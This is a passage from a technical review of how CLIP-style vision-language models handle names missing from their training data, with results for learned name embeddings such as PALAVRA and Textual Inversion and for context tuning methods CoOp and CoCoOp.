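| Plants and fungi | 113 / 56 | 53.2 / 55.7 | 15.7 / 33.7 |
| Pokémon | 89 / 39 | 35.8 / 34.1 | 15.5 / 58.6 |
| Architecture | 50 / 23 | 81.1 / 91.0 | 22.5 / 48.6 |
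| Attire | 53 / 28 | 68.9 / 82.1 | 16.2 / 64.6 |
| Folk art | 59 / 27 | 76.6 / 78.0 | 27.1 / 49.7 |
| Food | 53 / 27 | 80.7 / 81.7 | 8.9 / 56.9 |
| Landmarks | 59 / 30 | 86.4 / 93.0 | 25.7 / 93.4 |
| Average | 674 / 324 in total | 63.1 / 68.2 | 18.7 / 53.4 |

The averages are those in the paper, although the nine IP clustering figures actually average 67.4%.

Clustering accuracy is about 5 points lower for OOP concepts than for IP concepts, while zero-shot accuracy is about 35 points lower. If the image encoder had mixed up the pictures of unfamiliar things, clustering should have suffered about as much as classification. The problem therefore most likely lies with the names, as when a linear probe does well and typed names do badly. Food is the extreme case, with the image features grouping 81% of the OOP pictures correctly and the typed names identifying only 9%. Folk art has the highest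 OOP zero-shot accuracy, 27.1%, which is still little more than half the IP figure.

All of these results are above chance. Random guessing would be right 1.9% of the time among the 53 foods and about 1.5% of the time on average across the nine OOP lists. The text features of OOP names therefore carry some information about the things they name.

The comparison shows that the text and image features are mismatched, but not which of them is out of place. Image features can form tight clusters and still lie in the wrong region, close to the names of other things. Moving the text features can correct the classification in either case, as long as the image clusters are separate.

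### What counts as a missing name

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to token embeddings that pretraining never connected with pictures. This explanation fits some names better than others. "Rio Grande Chirping Frog" is on the OOP list because the whole phrase is missing from the training data, but the model has learned "frog" and "Rio Grande" from other captions, though not the combination. The same is true of "Yellow Garden Slug" and "Italian Stream Frog".

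Other OOP names are unfamiliar spellings of familiar things. The foods include panna cotta in Japanese script, baguette in Chinese, and paella and goulash in Cyrillic. Of the 53 OOP foods, 46 have names in non-Latin scripts, compared with 12 of the 27 IP foods. The landmarks include the Acropolis in Greek and the Burj Khalifa in Arabic script. The word "paella" almost certainly occurs somewhere in 400 million mostly English captions, so the check of English equivalents must have missed some familiar concepts. Small differences in spelling also matter, because an exact search for "Lake Wānaka", another OOP landmark, misses captions that spell it "Lake Wanaka".

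A change of language alone can cause a gap of this size. Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues (2024), in *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment*, report that the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet was 68.4% with English class names, 21.7% with Italian, 4.1% with Japanese and 1.4% with Chinese. The objects were just as familiar in every language, so the very low score for food may reflect the scripts the names are written in more than the unfamiliarity of the dishes.

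A missing name also does not prove that pictures of the thing are missing. LAION-400M could contain thousands of photographs of paella with English captions, and photographs of a rare frog captioned only "frog". *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) measures how often LAION-400M captions mention different kinds of concept. On average, 2.16% of captions mention a given colour, and 0.0118% mention a given type of image post-processing. Nearly every photograph contains colours, so captions leave out much of what the pictures show.

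So high clustering accuracy for OOP landmarks is unsurprising if the image encoder has already learned from many captioned photographs of the same buildings. OOP clustering accuracy averages 79% in the five domains with many foreign-language names and 44% in the other four.

### How much of the gap remains

The other four domains (animals, insects, plants and Pokémon) provide a better test because their names are in the Latin alphabet and, for the living things, both groups of pictures come from iNaturalist. Averaged over the four, clustering accuracy is 43.6% for OOP concepts and 45.1% for IP concepts, so the image features separate concepts about equally well in both groups. Zero-shot accuracy is 16.9% for OOP concepts and 41.8% for IP concepts. The main finding therefore holds without the non-Latin scripts, although the zero-shot gap shrinks from 35 points to 25.

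The Pokémon come closest to truly new concepts. Sprigatito, Fuecoco and many other OOP characters come from games released in 2022, the year after LAION-400M appeared, so the dataset can't contain their names or pictures. The image features cluster slightly better for the OOP characters than for older ones such as Bulbasaur, but zero-shot accuracy is 15.5% for the OOP characters and 58.6% for the IP ones.

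Part of the remaining gap arises because each domain has about twice as many OOP classes as IP classes, which makes the OOP task harder even with perfect names. CLIP lost nearly a tenth of its accuracy when Zhou and colleagues doubled the number of options by putting base and new names in one list. A similar loss would lower the IP average on LAION-Beyond from 53% to about 49%, still far above the OOP average of 19%. More classes normally make clustering harder too, yet the OOP concepts clustered nearly as well as the IP concepts.

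Fame is harder to rule out. The IP landmarks include Niagara Falls, Stonehenge and the Golden Gate Bridge, while the OOP landmarks include Fotevikens Museum in Sweden and the town of Juayúa in El Salvador. As in the frequency audits, things whose names appear often in the training data may also be easier to recognise, and the benchmark does not separate the effect of name frequency from that of ease of recognition.

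In some domains, the image features are probably also part of the problem. The animal images cluster poorly in both groups, at 37% and 40%, and many of the classes are frogs, snails and slugs that differ only in small details. Even when Chen and colleagues learned new name embeddings from four pictures per class, accuracy on the OOP animals reached only 52%.

However, features that cluster poorly can still give high accuracy with good names. With learned names, accuracy on the OOP Pokémon rose to 78%, more than twice their clustering accuracy. Even without any adaptation, typed names identify 58.6% of the IP Pokémon pictures, while clustering sorts only 34.1% correctly. Pictures of one character range from game screenshots to trading cards and figurines, and clustering may group them by style instead of by character.

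### More data and larger models

Chen and colleagues also tested whether larger training sets close the gap. They searched the captions of LAION-2B and LAION-5B, dropped any OOP names they found, and used the remaining names to test models trained on each dataset. Models trained on LAION-2B were similarly accurate on OOP and IP concepts, while those trained on LAION-5B were clearly more accurate on OOP concepts.

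The set of concepts changed along with the model, so this does not show that missing names have become easier than known ones. The domain results for LAION-5B cover only animals, insects, plants and Pokémon, and leave out the foods, clothes and buildings with foreign names. Removing names also shortens the OOP lists, which makes the task easier. Unadapted OpenCLIP scored 21.7% to 34.3% in these four domains, compared with 15.5% to 19.7% in the LAION-400M version, but the shorter lists could explain some or all of the increase.

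To allow for the different numbers of classes, Chen and colleagues also calculate a "class-balanced" accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}_{\text{OOP}}=\frac{N_{\text{OOP}}}{N_{\text{IP}}+N_{\text{OOP}}}\times\text{accuracy}_{\text{OOP}}$$

Here N is the number of classes in each group, and the IP formula is analogous. This correction does not make the groups comparable. If the model scored 50% on both groups of the LAION-400M version, the balanced figures would be 34% for OOP and 16% for IP, because that version has 674 OOP classes and 324 IP classes. The claim that misalignment gets worse with LAION-2B depends on this measure, so it has little support.

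Chen and colleagues made a more informative comparison by testing six models on the same Pokémon names: OpenAI's ViT-B/16, three OpenCLIP models of increasing size and two large models from EVA-CLIP, another open family. Zero-shot accuracy hardly improved with larger models and datasets, but learned name embeddings greatly improved accuracy for all six.

The result covers only one domain, which is a narrow basis for a general rule, but it is plausible for names this new. A dataset collected before the character Fuecoco existed cannot connect that name with a picture, however many captions it contains. More data can help with rare names, as the results on Let It Wag! showed, because those names do occur in the captions.

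### Bigger text encoders

Larger CLIP models usually have both a larger image encoder and a larger text encoder. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) varied the two sizes separately. They paired five image encoders (10 to 352 million parameters) with six text encoders (3 to 145 million) and trained all 30 pairs on CC3M and again on CC12M.

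For most image encoders, average accuracy over 30 zero-shot tasks rose and then fell as the text encoder grew. With an image encoder the size of ViT-B/16's, a text encoder of 37 million parameters averaged 38.4% over three training runs, and one of 145 million averaged 37.6%. This was the smallest decline. Declines were steeper with small image encoders, and steepest on fine-grained tasks such as telling apart cars, flowers or aircraft. Linear probes showed no decline, so the image features had not deteriorated. On captioned photographs, matching image and text features had moved further apart.

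Char and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. The largest text encoders fitted the training captions most closely and were also better at matching CC12M image-caption pairs held out from training, but they did worse on other datasets. Doubling the weight decay on the text encoder, which penalises large weights, raised the accuracy of the encoder pair with 145 million text parameters by 2.3 points. Char and colleagues did not test names missing from the captions, and they expect that the effect might shrink or disappear with larger training sets. A bigger text encoder trained on the same captions would still have no more information than a smaller one about a name that the captions do not contain.

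### Text encoders with knowledge from elsewhere

A large language model is trained on far more text than the captions, so it may encode that the Rio Grande chirping frog is a small frog from southern Texas even if no caption mentions the species. Ruthardt and colleagues tested whether such knowledge carries over to pictures. They trained only a linear layer to connect a frozen language model to DINOv2, a frozen image encoder trained without text. They trained the layer on one set of classes and tested it on others whose names were not used in its training.

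Average accuracy over four datasets was 4.5%, close to guessing, when arbitrary codes replaced the names. With real names, it was 14.2% for BERT-Large, an older language model, and 42.8% for Gemma-2 9B. Language models that scored higher on a general test of knowledge and reasoning tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.77. These results suggest that a language model can help match a name to images even if it was trained on the name only in text. They are the best evidence that a different text encoder could improve recognition of some OOP names.

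It also helps with foreign languages. Ruthardt and colleagues trained a larger connecting network on 8.5 million image-text pairs, using Llama-3 8B as the language model. Their system, ShareLock, reached 38.7% on ImageNet with Chinese names, against CLIP's 1.4%, and 19.8% with Japanese names, against 4.1%. It remained behind CLIP with English names (62.0% against 68.4%) and on aircraft types (10.9% against 24.4%), but CLIP had been trained on 47 times as many pairs.

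Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2CLIP*, started from trained CLIP models and replaced their text encoders with Llama 3.1 8B, which they had first fine-tuned to tell captions apart. They then trained the image encoder and a small adapter on 15 million image-caption pairs. In a retrieval test, one model that had been trained only on English found the right Chinese caption for 4.4% of the pictures with its original text encoder and 90.6% with the new one.

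However, the replacement slightly lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet's English class names, from 75.5% to 74.3%, while a linear probe on its image features improved from 83.9% to 84.4%. Huang and colleagues suggest that retrieval mostly involves common words, whereas classification has to distinguish many class nouns that are "often obscure". They expect more training data to reduce the drop in accuracy but have not tested this. *Language-Image Alignment with Fixed Text Encoders* (2025) also finds that using a fixed language model as the text encoder gives no advantage on ImageNet after training on short captions (58.3%, compared with 58.4% for an ordinary OpenCLIP model).

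These results are compatible if a language model mainly helps with names that appear in its training text but seldom or never in captions. Most ImageNet names are already common in captions, which leaves little room for improvement. A name coined after the language model's training would still be a problem. Replacing the text encoder also means training the new one to match text with pictures, and even the smallest version of ShareLock needed 83,000 captioned pictures for this. The replacement also changes the text feature of every name, including those that already worked.

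## Adding one new word for one object: PALAVRA and Textual Inversion

*Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (Perera, Trager et al., 2025) traces learned token embeddings to language processing, where researchers tuned a few embeddings to adapt a frozen language model to a task. In 2022, two research groups with some members in common used this idea to add one particular object, such as a user's own mug, to a frozen model's vocabulary. One group wanted to find the object in photographs, and the other to generate images of it.

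### Finding one person's own object

Cohen, Gal and colleagues (2022), in *This is my unicorn, Fluffy*, consider a user who has a few photographs of an object and a word for its type, such as "skirt". The user later searches an image collection with a free-form sentence, such as one about that skirt on a stone path. The collection also holds other skirts, and the same skirt in other places, so the model must use both the learned name and the rest of the sentence. The user supplies no counterexamples, because a good set of other skirts would be tedious to assemble.

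Their method, PALAVRA (Portuguese for "word"), works as follows:

1. **Train an inversion network, once for all users.** It takes the image features of several pictures of one thing and outputs a token embedding. The training pictures show the 1,000 most frequent concepts in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. To reach beyond these, Cohen and colleagues also trained it on captions in which they had swapped the concept for a similar one from a list of 20,000.
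2. **Predict a first embedding.** The network receives the user's photographs and outputs a starting point for the new name.
3. **Refine the embedding.** A few gradient steps adjust the embedding itself, with all networks frozen.
4. **Use it in sentences.** A placeholder stands for the name, followed by the type, as in "[name] skirt".

The inversion network learns through a cycle. It turns image features into a token embedding, and the frozen text encoder turns a template containing that embedding back into a text feature, which should resemble the image features at the start. For concept c, let f̄<sub>c</sub> be the average image feature and w<sub>c</sub> the resulting text feature. Half of the loss is

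$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\bar f_c,w_c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\cos(\bar f_c,w_{c'})}+\sum_{c'\neq c}e^{\cos(w_c,w_{c'})}}$$

and the other half swaps the roles of f̄ and w. The loss falls when a concept's text feature approaches its own pictures and moves away from the other concepts in the batch.

A second term pulls the predicted embedding towards the embedding of the concept's real word. On a test with fashion items, the network's unrefined predictions scored 22.1 with both terms but 16.1 with the cycle loss alone, below the 17.6 from just naming the item's type. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the cycle loss alone leads to sparse regions of the input space, where an embedding can satisfy the loss but still work poorly in sentences.

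For refinement, the type stands in for the missing counterexamples. If t is the text feature of "skirt", the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\bar f,w)}}{e^{\cos(\bar f,w)}+2e^{\cos(t,w)}}$$

so the name moves towards the user's photographs and away from skirts in general.

The scores in the table are mean reciprocal ranks, averaged over searches. A search scores 100 if the right picture comes first, 50 if it comes second and 10 if it comes tenth. DeepFashion2 has 50 clothing items in its test set, and YouTube-VOS has 251 objects and animals from video frames.

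| What the search uses | DeepFashion2 | YouTube-VOS |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence with the type only | 17.6 | 37.6 |
| Average of the user's photographs, no sentence | 13.8 | 38.2 |
| Average of photographs and sentence | 18.8 | 47.2 |
| Full sentence through a trained adapter | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| PALAVRA name in a bare template | 19.4 | 53.4 |
| PALAVRA name in the full sentence | 28.4 | 61.2 |

The method in the third row uses the same photographs and sentence as PALAVRA, but encodes them separately and then averages the results. PALAVRA outperforms it, which suggests that the text encoder combines an object with its surroundings better than averaging does. The adapter did reasonably well with the template it was trained on (13.4 and 35.5), but its scores fell sharply on free sentences because it had learned to alter the text features of one kind of sentence, from very few examples.

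Most of the benefit comes from refinement. When refinement started from a random embedding instead of the network's prediction, it still scored 27.5 on DeepFashion2 and 57.1 on YouTube-VOS.

Cohen and colleagues also used the names to outline objects in video frames, with an existing segmentation method built on CLIP. They counted an outline as correct if its overlap with the true outline was more than half of the area the two covered together. By this measure, PALAVRA did about 45% better than the best alternative. The bare template worked better here than the full sentence, probably because words about the surroundings drew the outline towards the surroundings.

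### Learning a name by drawing

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced Textual Inversion, which learns a name for an object from three to five pictures of it, for use in a text-to-image generator. The generator was a latent diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text encoder's output.

To train such a model, developers add noise to a compressed picture and have a network predict the noise. Textual Inversion reuses this loss but freezes both the generator and the text encoder, so only the embedding v of the new "pseudo-word" can change:

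$$v_*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_{z,y,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_\theta(y))\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here z is the compressed picture, z<sub>t</sub> is the same picture with noise added up to step t, and ε is the added noise. The prompt y is a neutral template such as "A photo of [name]", c<sub>θ</sub> is the text encoder, and ε<sub>θ</sub> is the network that predicts the noise. An embedding is good if it helps the generator restore the user's pictures, including their fine details.

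Gal and colleagues started v at the embedding of a rough description such as "cat" and trained it for 5,000 steps, which took about two hours on two graphics cards. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) needed only about seven minutes per object on one card with the larger generator SDXL.

A useful name has to produce the right object while letting the rest of the prompt shape the picture. Gal and colleagues used CLIP to measure both. To measure the first, they generated 64 pictures from "A photo of [name]" and compared them with the user's pictures. To measure the second, they generated pictures from prompts such as an oil painting of the object or the object on the moon, and compared them with the text of the prompt with the name removed.

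There was a trade-off between the two scores. A lower learning rate, or a penalty for moving away from the word for the object's type, kept the embedding near those of ordinary words. The generator then followed the sentence better but lost details of the object. A higher learning rate had the opposite effect. Using two or three embeddings per object gave about the same likeness as using one, but the generator followed the sentence less well. People's rankings of the pictures, with 600 responses per question, showed a similar trade-off.

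The likeness scores were about as high as those for real photographs of the object, but this is less impressive than it sounds because CLIP compares pictures mostly by their general content. Gal and colleagues caution that it is less sensitive to exact shape.

They also tried generating pictures from names learned by PALAVRA's method. The pictures often included the beach or moon from the prompt, but the object was badly distorted. A name may only need to record that a mug is black and white with something like writing on it to distinguish it from another mug, and that is too little detail to draw the mug. The test also used different generators, so the names may not be the only cause of the distortion.

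### Do names learned for drawing also work for recognition?

A learned name that can reproduce an object in detail can still be worse than a typed name at identifying it among many others. Agarwal and colleagues compared Textual Inversion names with typed names in CLIP ViT-L/14 on 80 Indian dishes, adding the dishes one at a time. With 8 to 10 dishes, the learned names were 15 to 22 points more accurate. Beyond about 13 dishes, the typed names did better, and with all 80 they reached 44.2% accuracy, compared with 34.9% for the learned names.

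The reconstruction loss never compares one dish with another. Two names can each generate good images of their own dish and still have text features so close together that a picture of either dish matches both names. The number of such pairs grows with the number of dishes.

In *Multi-Class Textual-Inversion Secretly Yields a Semantic-Agnostic Classifier*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) found a much larger deficit on 12 standard datasets. Names learned by Textual Inversion from 16 pictures per class averaged 40.0%, while typed names, which used no pictures, averaged 77.8%. Learned names can evidently fail even when there are few classes. On CIFAR10, which has ten classes of everyday things, they reached 31.2%, compared with 96.2% for typed names. The learned names' early lead on Indian dishes may therefore have been due more to poor typed names than to good learned ones.

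Wang and colleagues then add a comparison between classes to the training. At each step, they pick one picture from every class and compute the cosine between the learned name's text feature and each picture's feature. They then apply a softmax loss that falls as the name matches the picture of its own class more closely than the others. They start with finished Textual Inversion names and train them for only 100 more steps on this loss and the reconstruction loss together. Average accuracy rises from 40.0% to 82.0%.

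Typed names still did better on five of the twelve datasets, including Food101 (92.9% against 86.0%), where the names are mostly familiar. The largest gains over typed names were on flowers (95.9% against 78.7%) and satellite images (79.2% against 59.9%).

Training names to generate images seems to help recognition a little. On a pet-breed dataset with five pictures per class, accuracy was 88.7% with both losses and 83.7% when Wang and colleagues dropped the reconstruction loss and the Textual Inversion starting point. The added loss barely reduced the likeness of the generated images, but they measured likeness only with the prompt "a photo of a [name]", so we can't tell from this result whether the names still work in longer sentences.

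Perera and colleagues tested longer sentences too. They combined the reconstruction loss with a loss for distinguishing the object from others of its type. For one particular teapot, for example, the counterexamples were generated pictures of ordinary teapots. They also restricted the learned embeddings to the subspace spanned by the embeddings of about 100 descriptive words, such as "ceramic" and "red", because they expected an embedding built from adjectives to combine with other words as adjectives do. Each name had ten token embeddings.

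The next table compares three ways of training. The recognition columns give the chance, in percent, that a picture of the first kind scores higher than one of the second, so guessing would give 50. The drawing columns give the share of pictures in which CLIP identified the right object or setting, where guessing would give 17% for objects and 10% for settings.

| Training | Own object vs. others of its type | Ordinary objects of the type vs. other things | Object in drawing | Setting in drawing |
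|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition loss only | 100.0 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Reconstruction loss only | 58.9 | 70.5 | 97.5 | 11.8 |
| Both losses, within the subspace | 98.9 | 85.5 | 94.2 | 45.6 |

A name trained only for recognition picks out the special teapot perfectly but barely works as a name for teapots in general. If the name is trained only for generating images, the images nearly always show the teapot but almost never the requested setting. Combining the two losses reduces both problems, although more than half of the requested settings still fail to appear.

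The recognition figures come from only five objects, and those for the reconstruction loss vary widely, with a standard deviation of 42 points in the first column. In one case, a name trained only for generating images led the classifier to label every picture of the special teapot as an ordinary one.

On PALAVRA's DeepFashion2 test, Perera and colleagues scored 58.8, against 51.4 for names trained with the recognition loss alone and 28.4 for PALAVRA. Part of the gain came from generating images from several mixtures of two versions of the query, one with the learned name and one without, and searching with the mixture whose images best preserved both the object and the setting. They took PALAVRA's score from the 2022 paper, so some of the gap with PALAVRA could come from other differences in set-up, such as the number of token embeddings.

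### Why a learned name can drown out the sentence

Suppose a user has trained a name embedding for a toy unicorn, Fluffy, and searches for "Fluffy on a beach". The model returns images of Fluffy on the sofa, in the car and in bed. The results show the right toy, but the rest of the query has almost no effect on them.

Testing a name in a generic prompt does not reveal this problem. *Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval with Textual Inversion* (2023) learns a name from a single picture, then searches with that name plus text describing a change. With names trained without regularisation, the original picture ranked first in 99.72% of searches using a generic prompt, but the right picture ranked first in only 19.30% of searches using the added text. Regularisation that kept the names compatible with ordinary sentences raised the second figure to 23.54% without lowering the first. The follow-up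 *iSEARLE* (2024) likewise reports that regularisation is crucial for keeping learned embeddings among those of real words.

Unregularised embeddings differ from those of real words most visibly in length. Kim and colleagues found that Textual Inversion embeddings often have a length above 20, compared with about 0.4 for ordinary words. Perera and colleagues had measured a similar ratio of more than 50 to 1.

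The length of a token's embedding has little to do with its meaning. When Kim and colleagues searched for tokens whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as that of "apple", they got "apples", "fruit" and "peach". When they ranked tokens by Euclidean distance, which also depends on length, they got meaningless fragments.

Length does affect what the text encoder can do with a word. In CLIP's text encoder, each layer normalises its input x, computes an update from it and adds the update back:

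$$x_{\text{new}}=x+F(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$$

Because of the normalisation, the update stays about the same size however long x is. As an invented example, an update of length 1 at right angles to x would turn x by 68 degrees if x had length 0.4, but by less than 3 degrees if x had length 20. A long vector therefore passes through the layers almost unchanged, so the surrounding words have little effect on it.

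A very long embedding also obscures the word's position in the sentence. The encoder marks position by adding a small vector to the word's embedding, and when that embedding has length 20, normalisation shrinks the position vector to almost nothing. Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the position from the normalised vectors. It was always right for ordinary words but almost always wrong for Textual Inversion names. They also found that each layer turned the vectors of Textual Inversion names by 21 degrees on average, compared with 34 degrees for names they had trained at a normal length.

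These two effects explain why a learned name is little affected by the words around it, but only indirectly why those words lose their influence on the output. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) give separate evidence of that loss in *Mitigating Semantic Collapsing Problem in Generative Personalization with Test-Time Embedding Adjustment*. They put a learned name for one man's face into 200 varied sentences and tracked the encoded sentences during training. The encoded sentences became steadily more alike, and closer to simple ones such as "a photo of a [name]". Meanwhile, the name's embedding grew longer and its direction moved away from that of "man", the word it had started from.

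Shortening the embedding after training is not enough. When Kim and colleagues rescaled Textual Inversion names to normal length in SDXL, the score for matching the prompt rose from 0.292 to 0.466, but the score for likeness fell from 0.561 to 0.243. The training evidently depended on the length. Their method fixes the length from the start and learns only the direction, with a slight pull towards the word for the object's type. It scored 0.522 for matching the prompt and 0.450 for likeness.

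The pull on the direction also trades likeness for a higher prompt score. Without the pull, likeness rose to 0.507 and the prompt score fell to 0.436. With a pull five times as strong, likeness was 0.278 and the prompt score was 0.688. But on SANA, a newer generator that uses a language model as its text encoder, fixing the length improved the prompt score by more than 0.1 and left likeness almost unchanged.

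Bui and colleagues instead correct names that have already been learned, at the time they are used. In one setting, they turn the name's embedding a fifth of the way towards the embedding of the word for the object's type, and make it 1.5 times as long as that word's embedding. For Textual Inversion names of everyday objects, this improved the match with the whole prompt by 0.64 points and lowered likeness to the object by 2.34, both on CLIP's 100-point scale. The correction needs no training, but the gain is small.

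### Learned concepts in assistants

A multimodal assistant is a language model that receives a picture as a series of vectors, called visual tokens, alongside the words of a question. MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA, both from 2024, added personal concepts to such models. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) describes them as learning concept tokens while the assistant stays frozen, using easy counterexamples and hard ones that resemble the object. Yo'LLaVA trains the tokens on questions and answers, so a user can ask about a particular dog by name.

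In one experiment, *Yo'LLaVA* (2024) used 16 learned tokens for each subject and asked the assistant to explain them one by one. The answers overlapped a good deal (in several, the assistant said that the subject was a dog), but each also included features that the others did not. This is weak evidence of what the tokens encode, because an assistant can describe its own input incorrectly.

Training separate tokens for every new object becomes a burden when there are many objects or the user wants an answer at once. *Online-PVLM* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore generates concept embeddings at the time of use, without training for each concept, and introduces a test with 1,292 concepts. *Ego* (2026) takes these embeddings from the assistant's intermediate layers. *ReCoG* (2026) notes that many personalisation methods still need extra training or added modules.

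Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, learn embeddings for whole classes of rare objects, such as bollards in street scenes. They start each class embedding from the average of cropped pictures' features from the image encoder DINOv3, and train small networks to align these features with synonyms and descriptions from a language model. A small trained module then uses the embeddings to adjust the assistant's visual tokens. The system also compares the embeddings with the picture and adds the three most likely class names to the question as a hint. The embeddings themselves never replace a name in the question.

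On CODA-LM, a set of questions about driving scenes, this raised the score of the assistant LLaVA-1.5-7B from 46.5 to 72.8 out of 100. Adjusting the visual tokens alone raised it to 70.2, and hints alone raised it to 55.8. The stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 67.9 to 75.4. LLaVA's score on traffic cones, which are common in the dataset, rose by 30 points, about as much as on the rarer barriers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training the module on 10,727 question-answer pairs from the same dataset rather than from better knowledge of rare objects.

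## CoOp and CoCoOp: learning the template and leaving the name alone

Context tuning keeps the class name as written and learns the words around it, whereas PALAVRA and Textual Inversion keep the sentence and learn a new word to put in it. Zhou and colleagues brought context tuning to image-text encoders in 2021 with CoOp (Context Optimization), mainly to spare users the trial and error of finding a good template.

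### One context for every name

CoOp puts M trained vectors in front of the name. If c<sub>i</sub> stands for the ordinary token embeddings of class name i, the input to the text encoder g is

$$t_i=[v_1,v_2,\dots,v_M,c_i]$$

and the text feature of the class is g(t<sub>i</sub>). Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives the right class a high probability. For n training pictures with image features f and correct classes y, the loss is

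$$L(v_1,\dots,v_M)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(f,y)}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(g(t_y),f)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(g(t_j),f)/\tau)}$$

Training backpropagates the error through the frozen text encoder but updates only the M vectors. CoOp originally used 16 vectors, or 16 × 512 = 8,192 trained numbers. The later base/new experiments used four vectors (2,048 numbers), initialized to the embeddings of "a photo of a".

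CoOp beat hand-written templates by an average of about 15 points across 11 datasets, using 16 pictures per class and a ResNet-50 image encoder. The gain was over 45 points on satellite images and over 20 on textures, but only 4.8 on ImageNet. Satellite classes have ordinary names such as "forest" and "river", which the learned context can adapt to pictures taken from above.

CoOp also clearly outperformed hand-written templates with only two pictures per class, while a linear probe needed more than four to match them. All classes share the context, so one picture from each of 100 classes gives 100 pictures for fitting the same vectors. The 512 numbers in a learned name have to be fitted to the pictures of a single class, and Parisot and colleagues acknowledge that their learned names do worse than context tuning with one or two pictures per class.

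The learned context also carries over to other image styles. Zhou and colleagues trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches of the same classes. With ViT-B/16, a four-vector context scored 47.9%, slightly above the hand-written template's 46.2%, while a linear probe fell to 34.8%.

The vectors are hard to interpret. Their nearest vocabulary entries by Euclidean distance included "fluffy" and "paw" for pets and "enjoyed" for food, but most were unrelated fragments. Euclidean distance gives meaningless neighbours even for an ordinary word like "apple", so these matches may be weak evidence of what the vectors mean.

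### What happens to the other names

In the 2021 tests, every class had training pictures. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues applied their base/new protocol to CoOp and to a second method, CoCoOp. These are the averages over the 11 datasets, in percent, with 16 pictures per base class:

| Method | Base classes | New classes | Harmonic mean | All classes in one list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 | 65.22 |
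| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 | 65.55 |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 | 71.69 | 75.83 | 69.13 |

CoOp is 13 points more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on the base classes but 11 points less accurate on the new ones. The harmonic mean of its two accuracies is no better than CLIP's, and its accuracy is only 0.3 points higher when the model chooses among all the base and new names at once.

Accuracy drops on new classes because all classes share the context. A small change Δv in the context changes the text feature of class i by roughly J<sub>i</sub>Δv, where the matrix J<sub>i</sub> describes how that feature responds to each number in the context. Training optimizes Δv for the base classes, but Δv also changes the text feature of every other name, and the training loss does not depend on those features. A learned name embedding avoids this problem because it appears only in the sentence for its own class.

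The probabilities depend only on differences between similarities, so moving all the text features in the same way would do little harm, but it would not help separate the base classes either. To do that, the context has to move some names' features relative to others. This also shifts the new names' features relative to one another, and there are no training pictures of the new classes to correct the result.

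EuroSAT, the satellite dataset, has only ten classes, so CoOp fits 2,048 numbers to 80 pictures from five of them. Accuracy rises from 56.5% to 92.2% on those five and falls from 64.1% to 54.7% on the other five. On ImageNet, where 500 base classes constrain the context, new-class accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. The number of classes cannot fully explain the drop, because CoOp loses 9 points on the new classes of SUN397, which has 397 kinds of scene, but only 2 on those of a pet dataset with 37 breeds.

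### A context that depends on the picture

CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization) adjusts the context for each picture. A small network h, called the Meta-Net, takes the image feature f and outputs one vector, which CoCoOp adds to every context vector:

$$v_m(x)=v_m+h(f),\qquad m=1,\dots,M$$

The Meta-Net has two layers. The first reduces the 512 numbers to 32, and the second expands them back to 512. Its 2 × 512 × 32 = 32,768 weights bring the total to 34,816 trained numbers, excluding biases. Zhou and colleagues expected that a context describing the individual picture would depend less on the training classes.

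The extra parameters alone do not explain CoCoOp's improvement over CoOp. Increasing CoOp to 60 context vectors, or 30,720 parameters, lowered its accuracy on new ImageNet classes from 67.9% to 65.3%, whereas CoCoOp reached 70.4%. But CoCoOp still did worse than unadapted CLIP on the new classes of 7 of the 11 datasets, including aircraft, where it scored 23.7% against CLIP's 36.3%.

CoCoOp is also slow because it has to run every class name through the text encoder again for each picture, while CoOp can compute the text features once and reuse them. Khattak, Wasim and colleagues (2023), in *Self-regulating Prompts*, measured about 15 pictures per second for CoCoOp at test time and 1,344 for CoOp.

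CoCoOp's advantage on new classes may be smaller than the 8.5 points in the table. Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, retrained CoOp and got 68.0% on new classes instead of 63.2%, with almost the same base accuracy. That would reduce CoCoOp's lead to 3.7 points. A run by Parisot and colleagues gave 64.1%, much closer to the original. CoOp loses accuracy on new classes in all three runs, but how much evidently depends on details of the training.

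### Holding the text features in place

The length of training affects how well CoOp handles unknown classes. In *Overcoming the Pitfalls of Vision-Language Model Finetuning for OOD Generalization*, Zang, Goh and colleagues (2024) followed CoOp through 200 passes over the training pictures. Accuracy on the known classes levelled off while accuracy on the unknown ones kept falling. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because it was hard to find a point at which both accuracies were good.

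They also point out that published comparisons mix very different training lengths, such as 200 passes for CoOp and 10 for CoCoOp, so the methods have overfitted to different degrees. But the methods differ less in updates than in passes, because CoCoOp updates its numbers after every picture, while Yao and colleagues used batches of 32 for CoOp. With those batches, 200 passes amount to about 6 updates per training picture, compared with 10 for CoCoOp.

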